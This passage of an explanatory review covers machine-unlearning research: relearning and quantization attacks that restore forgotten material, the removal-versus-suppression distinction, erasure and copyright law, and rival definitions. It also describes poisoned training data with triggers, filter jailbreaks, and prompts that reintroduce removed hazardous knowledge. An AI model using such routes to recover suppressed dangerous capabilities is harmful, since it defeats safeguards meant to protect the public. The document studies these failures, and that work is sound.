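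Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts learned in pre-training, and so are easier to remove. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models about invented authors, so if Deeb and Roger are right, a method that deletes those facts may only hide what a model learned about real authors in pre-training.

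They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly present. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining.

The birthday experiments therefore have a control for each kind of error: one model that never had the facts and another that certainly still had them. The historical dates have neither control, because getting a model that had never read about those events would require pre-training one without them. The 88% figure relies on the assumption that knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model infer the year of another. That seems reasonable, but the format of the questions could still provide clues to the answers.

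Failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone, either. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, so that recovering one would not recover the others. Their method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because a skill can't be divided into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Recovery by rounding

Further training always carries some risk of teaching the model what it is supposed to have forgotten. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, avoids most of that risk because in its simplest form it uses no text. Developers routinely quantize models without intending to recover anything.

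Simple quantization rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives.

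Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model's weights, because large ones damage the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that three popular benchmarks used learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for Llama 3 8B's ordinary training. They expected rounding the weights to undo many of these changes and tested this on the News and Books collections from MUSE. The table gives scores for continuing a forgotten passage word for word. The methods marked "KL" keep the model's probabilities on the retain set close to the original model's.

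| Model | Books: full precision | Books: 4 bits | News: full precision | News: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 75.6 | 14.1 | 33.8 |
| NPO + retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 70.9 | 16.6 | 34.1 |

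Rounding hardly affected the retrained reference, but on News it brought three of the four altered models to within a point of the rounded original. On Books, the models from the two KL methods looked very close to the reference at full precision, so anyone who tested only at that precision could reasonably have concluded that the methods had deleted the novels' influence.

Plain gradient ascent, which ruins the model, scored zero before and after rounding. With 8 bits, scores changed little, as the arithmetic predicts.

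Zhang and colleagues report that methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness retained an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. On MUSE's questions about the *Harry Potter* novels, the retrained reference's score is 49% of the original's even though it never trained on the novels, so the 21% doesn't necessarily mean that forgetting was incomplete. The comparison with the rounded reference is stronger evidence than these averages.

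The proposed remedy is to use a larger learning rate, but only on the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. With this remedy, a model trained using NPO and a retain set scored zero on verbatim text from the books, even at 4 bits. With gradient ascent, the model also scored zero on that text, but the remedy lowered its score on a test of general factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero.

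### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some recovery tests teach the model the information they are meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so its training data could not have included these authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly, even though the authors are supposed to be unrelated.

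The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model guess the answers. GPT-4's frequent use of certain birth years and title words may partly explain this. If a researcher retrained an altered model on the retained authors and its score on the forgotten authors rose, the researcher could easily mistake the increase for recovery of forgotten material.

Prompts can also carry information. One kind of attack searches for a string of tokens that, placed before any question, makes the model answer correctly. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 100 can hold about

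$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\text{ bits}$$

The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the string could hold the answers to nearly 750 questions. That doesn't show that the search put them there.

Their other objection is that results depend on the form of the answer. After further training, some altered models chose the right letter about as often as the original model, but did much worse when scored on the probability they gave to the text of each answer. Hu and colleagues similarly found that relearning in RMU models easily restored answers to multiple-choice questions but not the ability to complete sentences. Pal (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning in tests before any recovery. Reports of recovery therefore need to specify which ability returned, since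 choosing the right letter and explaining the answer are different abilities.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test could add. They don't show that recovery tests in general are worthless, and their objection applies to some studies more than others. The control for Hu's book titles stayed at zero, and simple rounding adds no information about *Harry Potter*. The objection applies more strongly to Deeb and Roger's result for historical dates, which lacks a suitable control, than to their result for birthdays, which has one.

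### Restored features in image classifiers

The same control changes how the results of a study of image classifiers can be interpreted. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models that no longer recognise a class of image, such as birds, have lost the relevant features or merely stopped using them.

They started with a model that had gone through pre-training on a very large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to remove one class. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features, to find those most specific to birds. For each of these features, they compared the activation in the original model with that in the altered one and set a new value:

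$$\hat h=h_{\text{altered}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{altered}})$$

Jang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, whereas a value of 1 would copy the original model's value. If a feature measures 2 in the original and 0 in the altered model, the test sets it to 20. The rest of the altered network then classifies the image. If the result is "bird" again, they conclude that unlearning suppressed the class without deleting it.

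Most methods failed this test. Training on random labels had reduced accuracy on birds to zero, but restoration brought it back to 100% at all three layers tested. With SCRUB, accuracy rose from 6% to 100%. It stayed at zero for a method that resets some of the layers.

One of the 12 methods was retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained model on only the other nine classes, so it never saw the bird images in the forget set. Restoration raised its accuracy on birds from zero to between 95.7% and 99.6%. The researchers attribute this to features the model had learned in pre-training, and conclude that even retraining failed to delete them.

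If the company promised only to remove the fine-tuning images, this conclusion is backwards. The retrained model is the reference, so successful deletion should produce a similarly high restoration rate, and the method that stayed at zero does not match the reference. If the company promised to remove every feature that helps the model recognise birds, the study is right to count retraining as a failure, and the fair comparison is a model whose pre-training also left out birds.

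The test also takes activations from the original model and amplifies them tenfold. The size of this amplification may partly explain the strange result that the retrained model labels the images as birds, even though its fine-tuning included no examples with that label. The study is useful evidence about hidden features in image classifiers, but restoration alone doesn't show that the forget set's influence remained, and the study didn't test language models.

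### Skills learned from the forget set

Even when a model reproduces none of the original text, it may keep a skill or behavior that it learned from the forget set and that extends beyond the examples in that set. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability.

In one example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematics. The other company then demands that the developer remove the influence of the solutions.

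Suppose the original model solves 55% of new problems, and a model trained without the solutions solves 30%. The developer trains the original to refuse every problem in the unauthorized collection. The model now gets a perfect output-failure score because it no longer reproduces the solutions, but it has kept the skill it learned from them and still solves 55% of new problems.

Retraining equivalence requires the figure to fall to 30% rather than zero, because the model would have learned some mathematics from its textbooks anyway. On an ordinary benchmark, that 25-point loss could easily look like collateral damage, so Yoon and colleagues want separate tests for skills that the forget set plausibly taught, scored by closeness to the retrained reference. These tests use the same control as a relearning test, but the auditor only has to ask new questions.

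*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) likewise examines how far evaluations of forgetting generalize.

Researchers can use poisoned data (doctored training examples) to test for a derived capability without having to guess what it is. The attacker wants the model to make certain errors or to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input, and doesn't care whether it can recite the examples. If unlearning has the same effect as retraining without those examples, it should also remove the behavior they caused.

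Yoon and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues ran this experiment in a 2025 paper, using forget sets containing only poisoned examples. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of the poisoning across several kinds of attack and model. Cao and Yang had repaired their PDF detector by subtracting the doctored files' contributions, which later approximate methods don't do.

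*MUBox* (2025) also found mixed results on image classifiers, where success depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings. One method worked when the forget set contained 2,500 mislabelled images but failed to maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000. These experiments assume that the operator has found all the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) notes that if some remains undiscovered, even retraining can bring the bad behavior back.

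### Which promises a recovery breaks

Whether a successful recovery refutes a claim of unlearning depends on what the developer promised.

| Objective | Does recovery refute the claim? |
|---|---|
| Delete the diary's influence | Yes, if the retrained reference doesn't recover as much under the same test |
| Remove all knowledge of the novelist | Yes, if a model trained without any text about her doesn't recover as much |
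| Remove a capability | Yes, if the skill returns with much less training than a model without it would need, and the promise covers people who can alter the model |
| Make certain text less likely, or train the model to refuse | Only if the promise covers altered copies of the model |
| Block questions in a hosted service | No, if the promise concerns only the service's ordinary answers |

Keeping a model's weights private may not prevent relearning. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models without giving them the weights, and Hu and colleagues point out that this could be enough. They suggest that filtering prompts could be a simple defense. Rounding the weights can also bring back forgotten material without an attacker. If a company tests its model at full precision and then runs a 4-bit version to save money, ordinary users may get back passages that appeared forgotten in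 the tests.

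## Removal, suppression and what the law asks for, 2024–2026

If a relearning test brings back the quarrel in the diary, whether the company has met its legal duty depends on what the law gives the novelist. She may have a right to have the diary's effect removed from the weights, or only a right to stop the product from repeating what the diary says. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argued in December 2024 that people use "unlearning" for both, although the two goals need different methods and the law may treat them differently.

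### Removal and suppression

Removal, in their terms, means taking the influence of particular training data out of a model's weights, while suppression means keeping particular content out of its outputs. Retraining without the data is removal, and so are methods like SISA, which retrain less but give the same guarantee. They count most of what researchers do to language models as suppression, including NPO, which changes the weights but guarantees nothing about the forget set's influence. They say such methods have more in common with alignment (training a model to behave as its developer wants) than with unlearning.

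Achieving one goal doesn't achieve the other. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of training, a filter probably won't satisfy it, however well the filter works. In the other direction, a company could delete every record containing a woman's phone number, retrain, and still see the model produce the number, because other people's records have taught it what phone numbers look like. (As a practical risk this is remote. A model that picked seven digits at random would hit the right ones once in ten million tries. But removal can't rule it out.)

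### Methods meant to remove that may only suppress

A developer can also try to remove something and end up suppressing it. Ren and colleagues propose sorting methods by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate what the model knows about the forget set, or the trace of having trained on it. Suppression-intended methods are meant to restrict what the model outputs, even if it still holds the material. The table shows their grouping beside the stated aims of the developers of five methods.

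| Method | Group, according to Ren and colleagues | What its developers were trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on text sequences | Removal | Stop attackers extracting particular passages |
| NPO | Removal | Get a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set |
| RMU | Suppression | Take away dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak finds none |
| In-context unlearning | Suppression | Match a retrained model without changing the weights |
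| ECO | Suppression | Match a retrained model's answers |

The groups seem to depend more on how a method works than on its stated aim. LoRA, for example, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression whatever the training objective was meant to do, reasoning, perhaps rightly, that frozen weights can't lose anything.

Their mathematical definition doesn't separate the groups either. It asks for

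$$p_u=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}D(p,p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the retrained reference's output distribution, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that a method can reach, and $D$ is a measure of distance. Software that rewrote every answer to match the reference's would satisfy this perfectly, with the original weights untouched. Ren and colleagues also take the formula to mean that the model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set, which doesn't follow when the reference itself still gives some of the answers.

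Their review of whether gradient ascent and related methods remove anything is more useful. It describes a study that compared a model's activations for three groups of TOFU's invented authors: those it was meant to forget, those it was meant to keep, and others it had never seen. The activations for all three groups were similar at first. After unlearning, the kept and never-seen groups were still close together, but the forgotten group had moved far from both. If the model had really lost the forgotten authors, its activations for them should have resembled those for the never-seen group. It evidently still held information about them, and better forgetting scores tended to go with sharper separation.

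Ren and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to treat the forgotten material as a signal to answer as if the material were unknown. That would explain why naming an author the model was trained to forget also spoils its answer to a question about someone else. In one attack they cite, a model altered by gradient ascent gave the right answer when prompted with only part of a question. In another, researchers recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by searching for text to add to the prompts, though such a search can also find text that gives the model the answers.

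This evidence makes suppression the likelier explanation for many results, but it doesn't support Ren and colleagues' flat statement that gradient ascent "does not truly remove knowledge". In Deeb and Roger's experiment on invented birthdays, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set came close to producing a model that had never learned the facts. Ren and colleagues themselves say that no theory guarantees removal from a large language model and that no experiment can conclusively verify it. If a company told a regulator it had removed someone's data in this way, neither of them could confirm the claim.

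### Observed and latent information

Even perfect removal works only on records that someone can find. Bogen and colleagues call the contents of those records observed information. If the training data includes the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", the number is observed.

Latent information appears in no record, but the model can derive it from what it has learned. If one document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though this could be wrong, since he might join the party by video. Someone who wants that conclusion deleted can't identify a sentence that states it. Latent information can also be much more complicated. A model's idea of Marie Curie, justice or Cubism draws on a great many documents, and a list of them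 would have no obvious end.

For the novelist, the two requests about information in the weights can require different results here. If the diary supplies one premise of a deduction and the newspapers supply the other, retraining without the diary should block the deduction. If the newspapers supply both premises, the retrained reference model can still make the deduction. That satisfies the lawyer, who asked only for the diary's effect to be removed, but not the person who wanted all knowledge of the novelist removed.

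### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data. According to Ren and colleagues, this applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, or when the person has withdrawn consent. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the request. Exceptions include some research and data that another law requires the organisation to keep.

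Machine learning researchers often assume that this right applies to trained models, but Bogen and colleagues say that the question is still open. They consider it extreme to read the right as forcing a company to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the data of thousands of other people shaped it too. The assumption also matters less to the field than the introductions to its papers suggest. They found 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, more than half from that year. Only 106 of the 810 mentioned the GDPR or the "right to be forgotten" in the abstract.

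One European precedent concerns search engines. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to stop showing certain links when somebody in the EU searched for a person's name. Google didn't have to do this on its non-EU versions, and the ruling didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying information. Its measures had to prevent users from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them from trying. The court was applying what people usually describe as a right to deletion, but it accepted imperfect suppression.

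It isn't clear how far the comparison with search engines holds. A search engine links to pages that other people publish, whereas a company that trains a model has itself copied the data and used it to make something. A court could reasonably decide that a search engine only has to hide the link, but that the company has to do more than hide the answer.

The right remedy depends largely on the complaint. If the novelist objects that the company trained on her diary without her consent, a filter on the chatbot doesn't address that. Retraining without the diary might satisfy her, even if the new model could still infer things about her from text the company had used lawfully. But if strangers are getting her address from the chatbot, retraining without the diary may not help, because the address may also be in other documents.

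A harder example is a man whose records the company deleted before retraining. The new model has learned from people who resemble him, so it can still infer something about his health when a user types in his address, age and other public details. None of his records remain to be removed, so Bogen and colleagues think suppression may suit this case better, unless the company has stored the inference as a new record, which it might then have to delete.

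Finding a person's data is difficult too. If a woman asks an image company to delete pictures of her, the company has to decide whether to include family photographs and strangers' holiday photos in which she is walking past. Suppression is also difficult, because a filter needs information about what to block. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves that they feared others would share, so that it could recognise and take down copies.

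A person's data may also survive outside the weights, because chatbots now keep memories of conversations, search through files and save intermediate results. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that data in any of these places can return to a model whose weights no longer contain it. They treat deleting a stored memory, blocking an answer and changing the weights as separate operations that need separate tests. A test of the model alone can't establish that the whole product has met a deletion request.

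### The annulled Italian fine

Xu and colleagues cite the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in 2024 as a response to concerns that include models memorising personal information. They add that the fine was later set aside. The case has very little to do with erasure. According to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*, the Garante accused the company of failing to report a data breach, failing to show a legal basis for training on personal data, giving users inadequate privacy information and lacking proper age checks. The Garante also ordered a public information campaign.

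The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's appeal and annulled the whole order in March 2026. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which concerned which country's authority could decide the case, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as that establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that Italy's Garante should then have passed the file to Ireland instead of issuing its own decision that November.

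Lawyers disagree about this reasoning. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article about the judgment, finds it unpersuasive on the central question of jurisdiction. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully or what OpenAI would have to do if it hadn't, so neither the fine nor the annulment sets a precedent for or against unlearning.

### Copyright in the data, the weights and the output

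A company might copy a book when it assembles its training data, hold parts of the book in the model's weights, and reproduce passages in the model's answers. Bogen and colleagues deal mainly with the copying for training data and the reproduction in answers, under US law.

Copying for training may count as fair use, a defence that depends on the facts of each case, including the effect on the market for the original. In the most comparable cases, courts have allowed copies that a company made as an intermediate step toward something new. If a court rejects the defence, no form of unlearning undoes the copying, though the court might order removal as part of the remedy.

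Whether the weights contain a copy is a separate dispute. When Bogen and colleagues wrote, US courts had rejected the argument that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. If a court found a copy in the weights, a filter wouldn't remove it. US copyright law allows the destruction of infringing material, which could mean the model.

For outputs, the test is whether the text or image is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in the original. This test has no formula, so nobody can program a filter to apply it. Software can catch word-for-word passages, but it can't reliably tell a parody, which the law may permit, from a close imitation.

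Removing protected works from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model's output won't infringe either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, including people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and on no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still produces an image that a court might well find too similar to the character. No removal method could fix this, because the model never trained on the works in question.

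Suppression can block more than copyright protects. Euronews' *Vittoria del copyright* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT no longer helps people write like Hemingway, and called this a victory for copyright. Copyright protects particular expression, not ideas, so a writer's general style is harder to protect than his sentences.

The retrained reference could also be used as evidence in court, but neither side could easily use it to show whether a particular book caused a model's output. Independent creation is a defence to infringement, so a company might train a model without the plaintiff's book, show that it produces a similar passage, and argue that the book can't have been the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this argument tempting but incorrect, because the remaining data may contain other copies of the book or works based on it. A plaintiff might argue the reverse, that the book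 must have been the cause if the retrained model's output is different. But the difference may be chance, since two models trained on identical data can also answer differently. Training several models with the book and several without it would help to separate its effect from chance, but it would be very expensive and wouldn't solve the problem of other copies and derived works in the data.

### Dangerous information that a user can supply

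Even a perfectly retrained model may not satisfy a developer who wants it to be incapable of something. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model knows what a cat is, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. To stop it from ever reasoning about tigers, the developer removes the concept completely. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. If a user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

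They call this ununlearning. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the altered one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, then with a suitable prompt

$$M(\hat{X})\approx\hat{M}(\text{prompt}+\hat{X})$$

so the altered model responds much as the original did. Their more serious example is a model that has lost the word "bomb" but kept its chemistry. A user who describes the substance by its properties, without naming it, may still get a recipe.

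A model that had never seen the deleted text would behave the same way. Shumailov and colleagues infer that no unlearning method can solve the problem, since none can do better than never having trained on the material. They limit the argument to cases where a developer wants to prevent a kind of use, and explicitly exclude privacy. This limit matters for the novelist because, if a user pastes a page of the diary into the prompt and the model discusses it, her lawyer can't call that a failure to delete the diary's effect. A model retrained without the diary would discuss the page too.

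Deleting more text is of limited help. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and removing all of that chemistry would make the model much less useful.

The argument is sound, but Shumailov and colleagues offer it without experiments, and it doesn't settle how much removal would help in practice. The user has to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Somebody who can already describe every step of making a weapon gains little from a model that repeats them, and somebody who knows nothing has nothing to supply. The people to worry about are in between. One might have a recipe from elsewhere and need the difficult parts explained, while another might lack a single chemical reaction that looks harmless when he asks about it. Removing specialist knowledge could still make both work harder.

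Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need filters to stop users reintroducing what the model has unlearned. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context.

### "Unlearning" in policy

Policymakers have heard more hopeful accounts of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues quote the May 2024 interim international report on AI safety, which told governments that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones useful for making bioweapons. Ren and colleagues argue that privacy and AI laws imply a growing need for unlearning. But they rely partly on a 2023 US executive order that the government has since rescinded. They also cite an article of the EU's AI Act that, as they describe it, requires developers to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and neither duty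 covers what should happen to a model's weights.

*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a meeting the Future of Privacy Forum held in July 2025, where four academic researchers talked to data protection regulators from around the world. The researchers agreed that developers weren't yet routinely retraining models or directly changing their weights to achieve unlearning. Most were using filters. Ren and colleagues likewise knew of no commercial product that claimed to offer unlearning.

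One suggestion at the meeting was to collect deletion requests and process them together the next time the company retrained its model. But one of the researchers expected companies to build new models from scratch less often as they update their existing ones. Companies might also worry that removing a lot of data at once would make the new model worse.

The meeting's advice was to match the test to the purpose, checking for recitation if the concern is copyright and for the facts in any wording if it is privacy. Both tests examine the model's outputs and produce a probability, so a regulator can't get a yes-or-no answer from them about whether the data is gone.

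The summary repeats four of the five warnings in Bogen and colleagues' paper almost word for word. Two of the four researchers at the meeting co-wrote that paper, so the summary isn't independent support for it. The participants didn't fully agree. At least one pointed out that users can jailbreak filters, and argued that what a model stores matters even if it rarely outputs it. Bogen and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that people often really want suppression, and suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a company took reasonable steps, without expecting perfect results.

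The participants also disagreed about what "unlearning" means. The strict definition covers only retraining and changes to the weights meant to imitate retraining, while the broad one also includes filters. A company that has only added a filter could therefore tell a regulator that it has unlearned someone's data, and the claim would be true under the broad definition but false under the strict one. Gray and Smith don't choose between the definitions, and they take no position on whether personal information "exists within a model" in the legal sense.

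## Competing proposals for what the word should mean, 2025–2026

Three papers from 2026 propose different definitions of "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues, in a paper for ICML, reserve the word for retraining equivalence. Triantafillou and colleagues call that goal "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, given only some examples of it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) proposes defining it by statistical guarantees about a model's outputs, without reference to a retrained model.

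### The definitions side by side

Let $D$ be the full training data, $F$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $M$ the model after the change. Yoon and colleagues require

$$\text{Dist}\big(M,\;A(D\setminus F)\big)\le\tau$$

where Dist measures how far apart two distributions of models are, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed. They leave the measure open, so it can compare the models' weights or their answers to a set of prompts. Only the retrained reference is fixed.

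Triantafillou and colleagues use the same condition for untraining. For unlearning, they change what the reference leaves out:

$$\text{Dist}\big(M,\;A(D\setminus F_{\text{full}})\big)\le\tau$$

$F_{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept or behavior, but the developer has only $F$, a representative subset. The names "untraining" and "unlearning" come from the statistical distinction between training, which reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, and learning, which means doing better on new examples of the same kind. Untraining therefore undoes the effect of the examples in $F$, while unlearning has to generalize beyond them. The two goals are the same if $F$ contains all of $F_{\text{full}}$.

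Alkhatib and colleagues start from a check that gives each output a grade and passes it if the grade reaches a threshold. They then require

$$P_{\text{retain}}(\text{pass})\ge 1-\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{forget}}(\text{fail})\ge\beta$$

The probabilities are over new inputs, which include both the kind the model should still handle and the kind it should forget. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.99$, the model must pass on at least 95% of the inputs it should still handle and fail on at least 99% of those it should forget.

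| | Yoon and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues | Alkhatib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlearning" means | Matching a model trained without the forget set | Matching a model trained without any example of the concept | Keeping outputs within chosen error limits |
| Their name for matching a model retrained without the forget set | Machine unlearning | Untraining | Indistinguishability |
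| The developer must supply | An exact forget set | Representative examples | A grading rule, limits and test inputs |
| Could a filter on an unchanged model count? | No | No | Yes |

### A thousand toxic passages

Suppose a company's training data contains 1,000 toxic passages. The company finds 100 and uses them as its forget set. Its model gives a toxic reply to 30% of provocative prompts.

One possible reference, the partial reference, is trained on everything except those 100 passages, including the other 900, and gives toxic replies 28% of the time. The clean reference is trained on none of the 1,000 and still does so 8% of the time, because it can produce insults from ordinary words. The company has also set a limit of 5% on toxic replies.

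Of three altered models, the one at 28% also matches the partial reference in all other behavior, and the one at 8% also matches the clean reference in all other behavior.

| Toxic replies after the change | Unlearning for Yoon and colleagues? | Unlearning for Triantafillou and colleagues? | Unlearning for Alkhatib and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | Yes | No | No |
| 8% | No | Yes | No |
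| 2% | No | No | Yes, if it still handles ordinary prompts |

Each definition accepts one model and rejects the two that the others accept.

The 28% model has barely changed, which is correct if the aim is to remove the effect of those 100 passages, because the model learned nearly all the same things from the other 900. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that untraining may mean leaving the model alone when the forget set contains only examples the model hasn't memorized. The same applies to a single record under strict differential privacy, but the protection weakens as the forget set grows. A limit of $\varepsilon=0.1$ for one record becomes 10 for 100 records, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000.

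Anyone who wrote one of the 100 passages and asked for its deletion should get the 28% model, but users who complain about insults would find that model useless. It's harder to say who needs exactly 8%, because a company worried about toxicity would presumably prefer 2% if nothing else got worse.

The clean reference also depends on how the concept is interpreted. If all 100 passages insult politicians, the concept they represent could be insults to politicians, toxic text in general, or angry writing about politics. Each reading gives a different $F_{\text{full}}$ and so a different reference. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial set doesn't identify a behavior uniquely, and they call their definition a sketch. They also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because no particular set of training examples is the obvious one to leave out. Yoon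 and colleagues object to concept removal because someone has to choose the concept's boundary, and choosing $F_{\text{full}}$ requires the same decision.

The two references also need different audits. A membership inference attack on the 100 passages tests whether they left a trace in the model, which is the right test for untraining. A model could pass it and still retain toxicity learned from the other 900. To check for unlearning, an auditor could try the attack on toxic passages outside the forget set.

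### When only some of the bad data is known

The clean reference makes more sense as a target when the 1,000 passages are doctored data. The operator then wants the model she would have had if the attacker had never touched the dataset, even if she hasn't found all the doctored data.

Researchers call this problem corrective unlearning. A 2024 study by Goel and colleagues compared full discovery, where the forget set contains all the corrupted data, with partial discovery, where it contains only the part that someone has found. Triantafillou and colleagues, who cite the study, say that methods developed for full discovery failed catastrophically in partial discovery.

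A perfect untraining method should fail here, because it would reproduce the partial reference, which was trained on the corrupted data that nobody had found. *Potion* made a similar point about retraining itself. Failing here therefore doesn't mean that a method is bad at the job it was designed for. But the result does show that operators can predict very little about partial discovery from a good score in full discovery, which is the best practical argument for having two words.

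It also raises two questions that the single word had hidden: how much of the corrupted data an operator has to find before a method can generalize to the rest, and when she should look for more examples instead of relying on the method. The answers probably depend on the corruption. Triantafillou and colleagues report that Schoepf and colleagues began studying in 2025 how the corruption's statistical regularity affects the result. For example, an identical mark in the corner of every doctored image would be very regular, unlike random mislabelling.

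### The same work under different labels

The proposals also sort existing research differently.

| Work | Yoon and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues' gradient ascent on text sequences | Likelihood suppression | Untraining |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | Knowledge editing | Untraining |
| RMU on dangerous subjects | Representation obfuscation | Unlearning |
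| NPO | Likelihood suppression | Left open |

These labels conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues mostly describe what a method does to the model, while Triantafillou and colleagues describe what the researchers wanted to remove. Both descriptions fit the work of Jang and colleagues, who wanted particular passages gone, which is an untraining problem, and tackled it by making those passages less likely.

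In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou and colleagues list *Who's Harry Potter?* as an attempt to remove copyrighted sentences from the books. But Eldan and Russinovich's forget set and training covered the whole subject of Harry Potter, which looks more like unlearning by Triantafillou and colleagues' own definitions.

Triantafillou and colleagues also ask whether NPO's squeezing effect, in which a suppressed answer comes back in other words, is a failure, since nobody has said whether NPO is for untraining or unlearning. They describe the proposed remedy, suppressing the model's other confident answers too, as turning an untraining method into an unlearning one. This is too generous to NPO, which also fell short at untraining because its answers were closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's were.

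Alkhatib and colleagues' definition does not depend on the mechanism or the original aim. None of the four works in the table certifies an error limit on outputs, so as published, none meets the definition. Any of the resulting models could meet it later if someone tested the model and the limits held.

### Guarantees about outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues ask whether a person would prefer a model that never trained on her data but may still reveal private information about her, or one that did train on her data but is certified not to reveal it. They prefer the certified model, and suggest guarantees such as a probability of at most 1% of emitting a user's private information, or at most 5% of producing harmful content.

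A tester can check promises like these without a retrained model. In the simplest case, the tester draws $n$ prompts at random from the kind the promise covers and sees no bad output. If the true rate of bad outputs were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. With 59 prompts and $p=0.05$, that chance is just under 5%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Making the same claim for a limit of 1% takes 299 prompts. For more complicated cases, Alkhatib and colleagues recommend learn-then-test, a framework that uses a labelled sample to choose a grading threshold that meets the limits.

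They work out one case in detail using conformal prediction, which makes a classifier return a set of labels instead of a single guess, with sets large enough to include the right label at a chosen rate. Suppose the rate is 95%, and tests on labelled images show that this requires including every label the model gives a probability of at least 10%. If the model gives a picture a 60% probability of being an owl, 25% a hawk and 3% a cat, the set is owl and hawk. Unlearning then means that the sets include the right label for nearly all retained inputs and leave it out for most forgotten ones.

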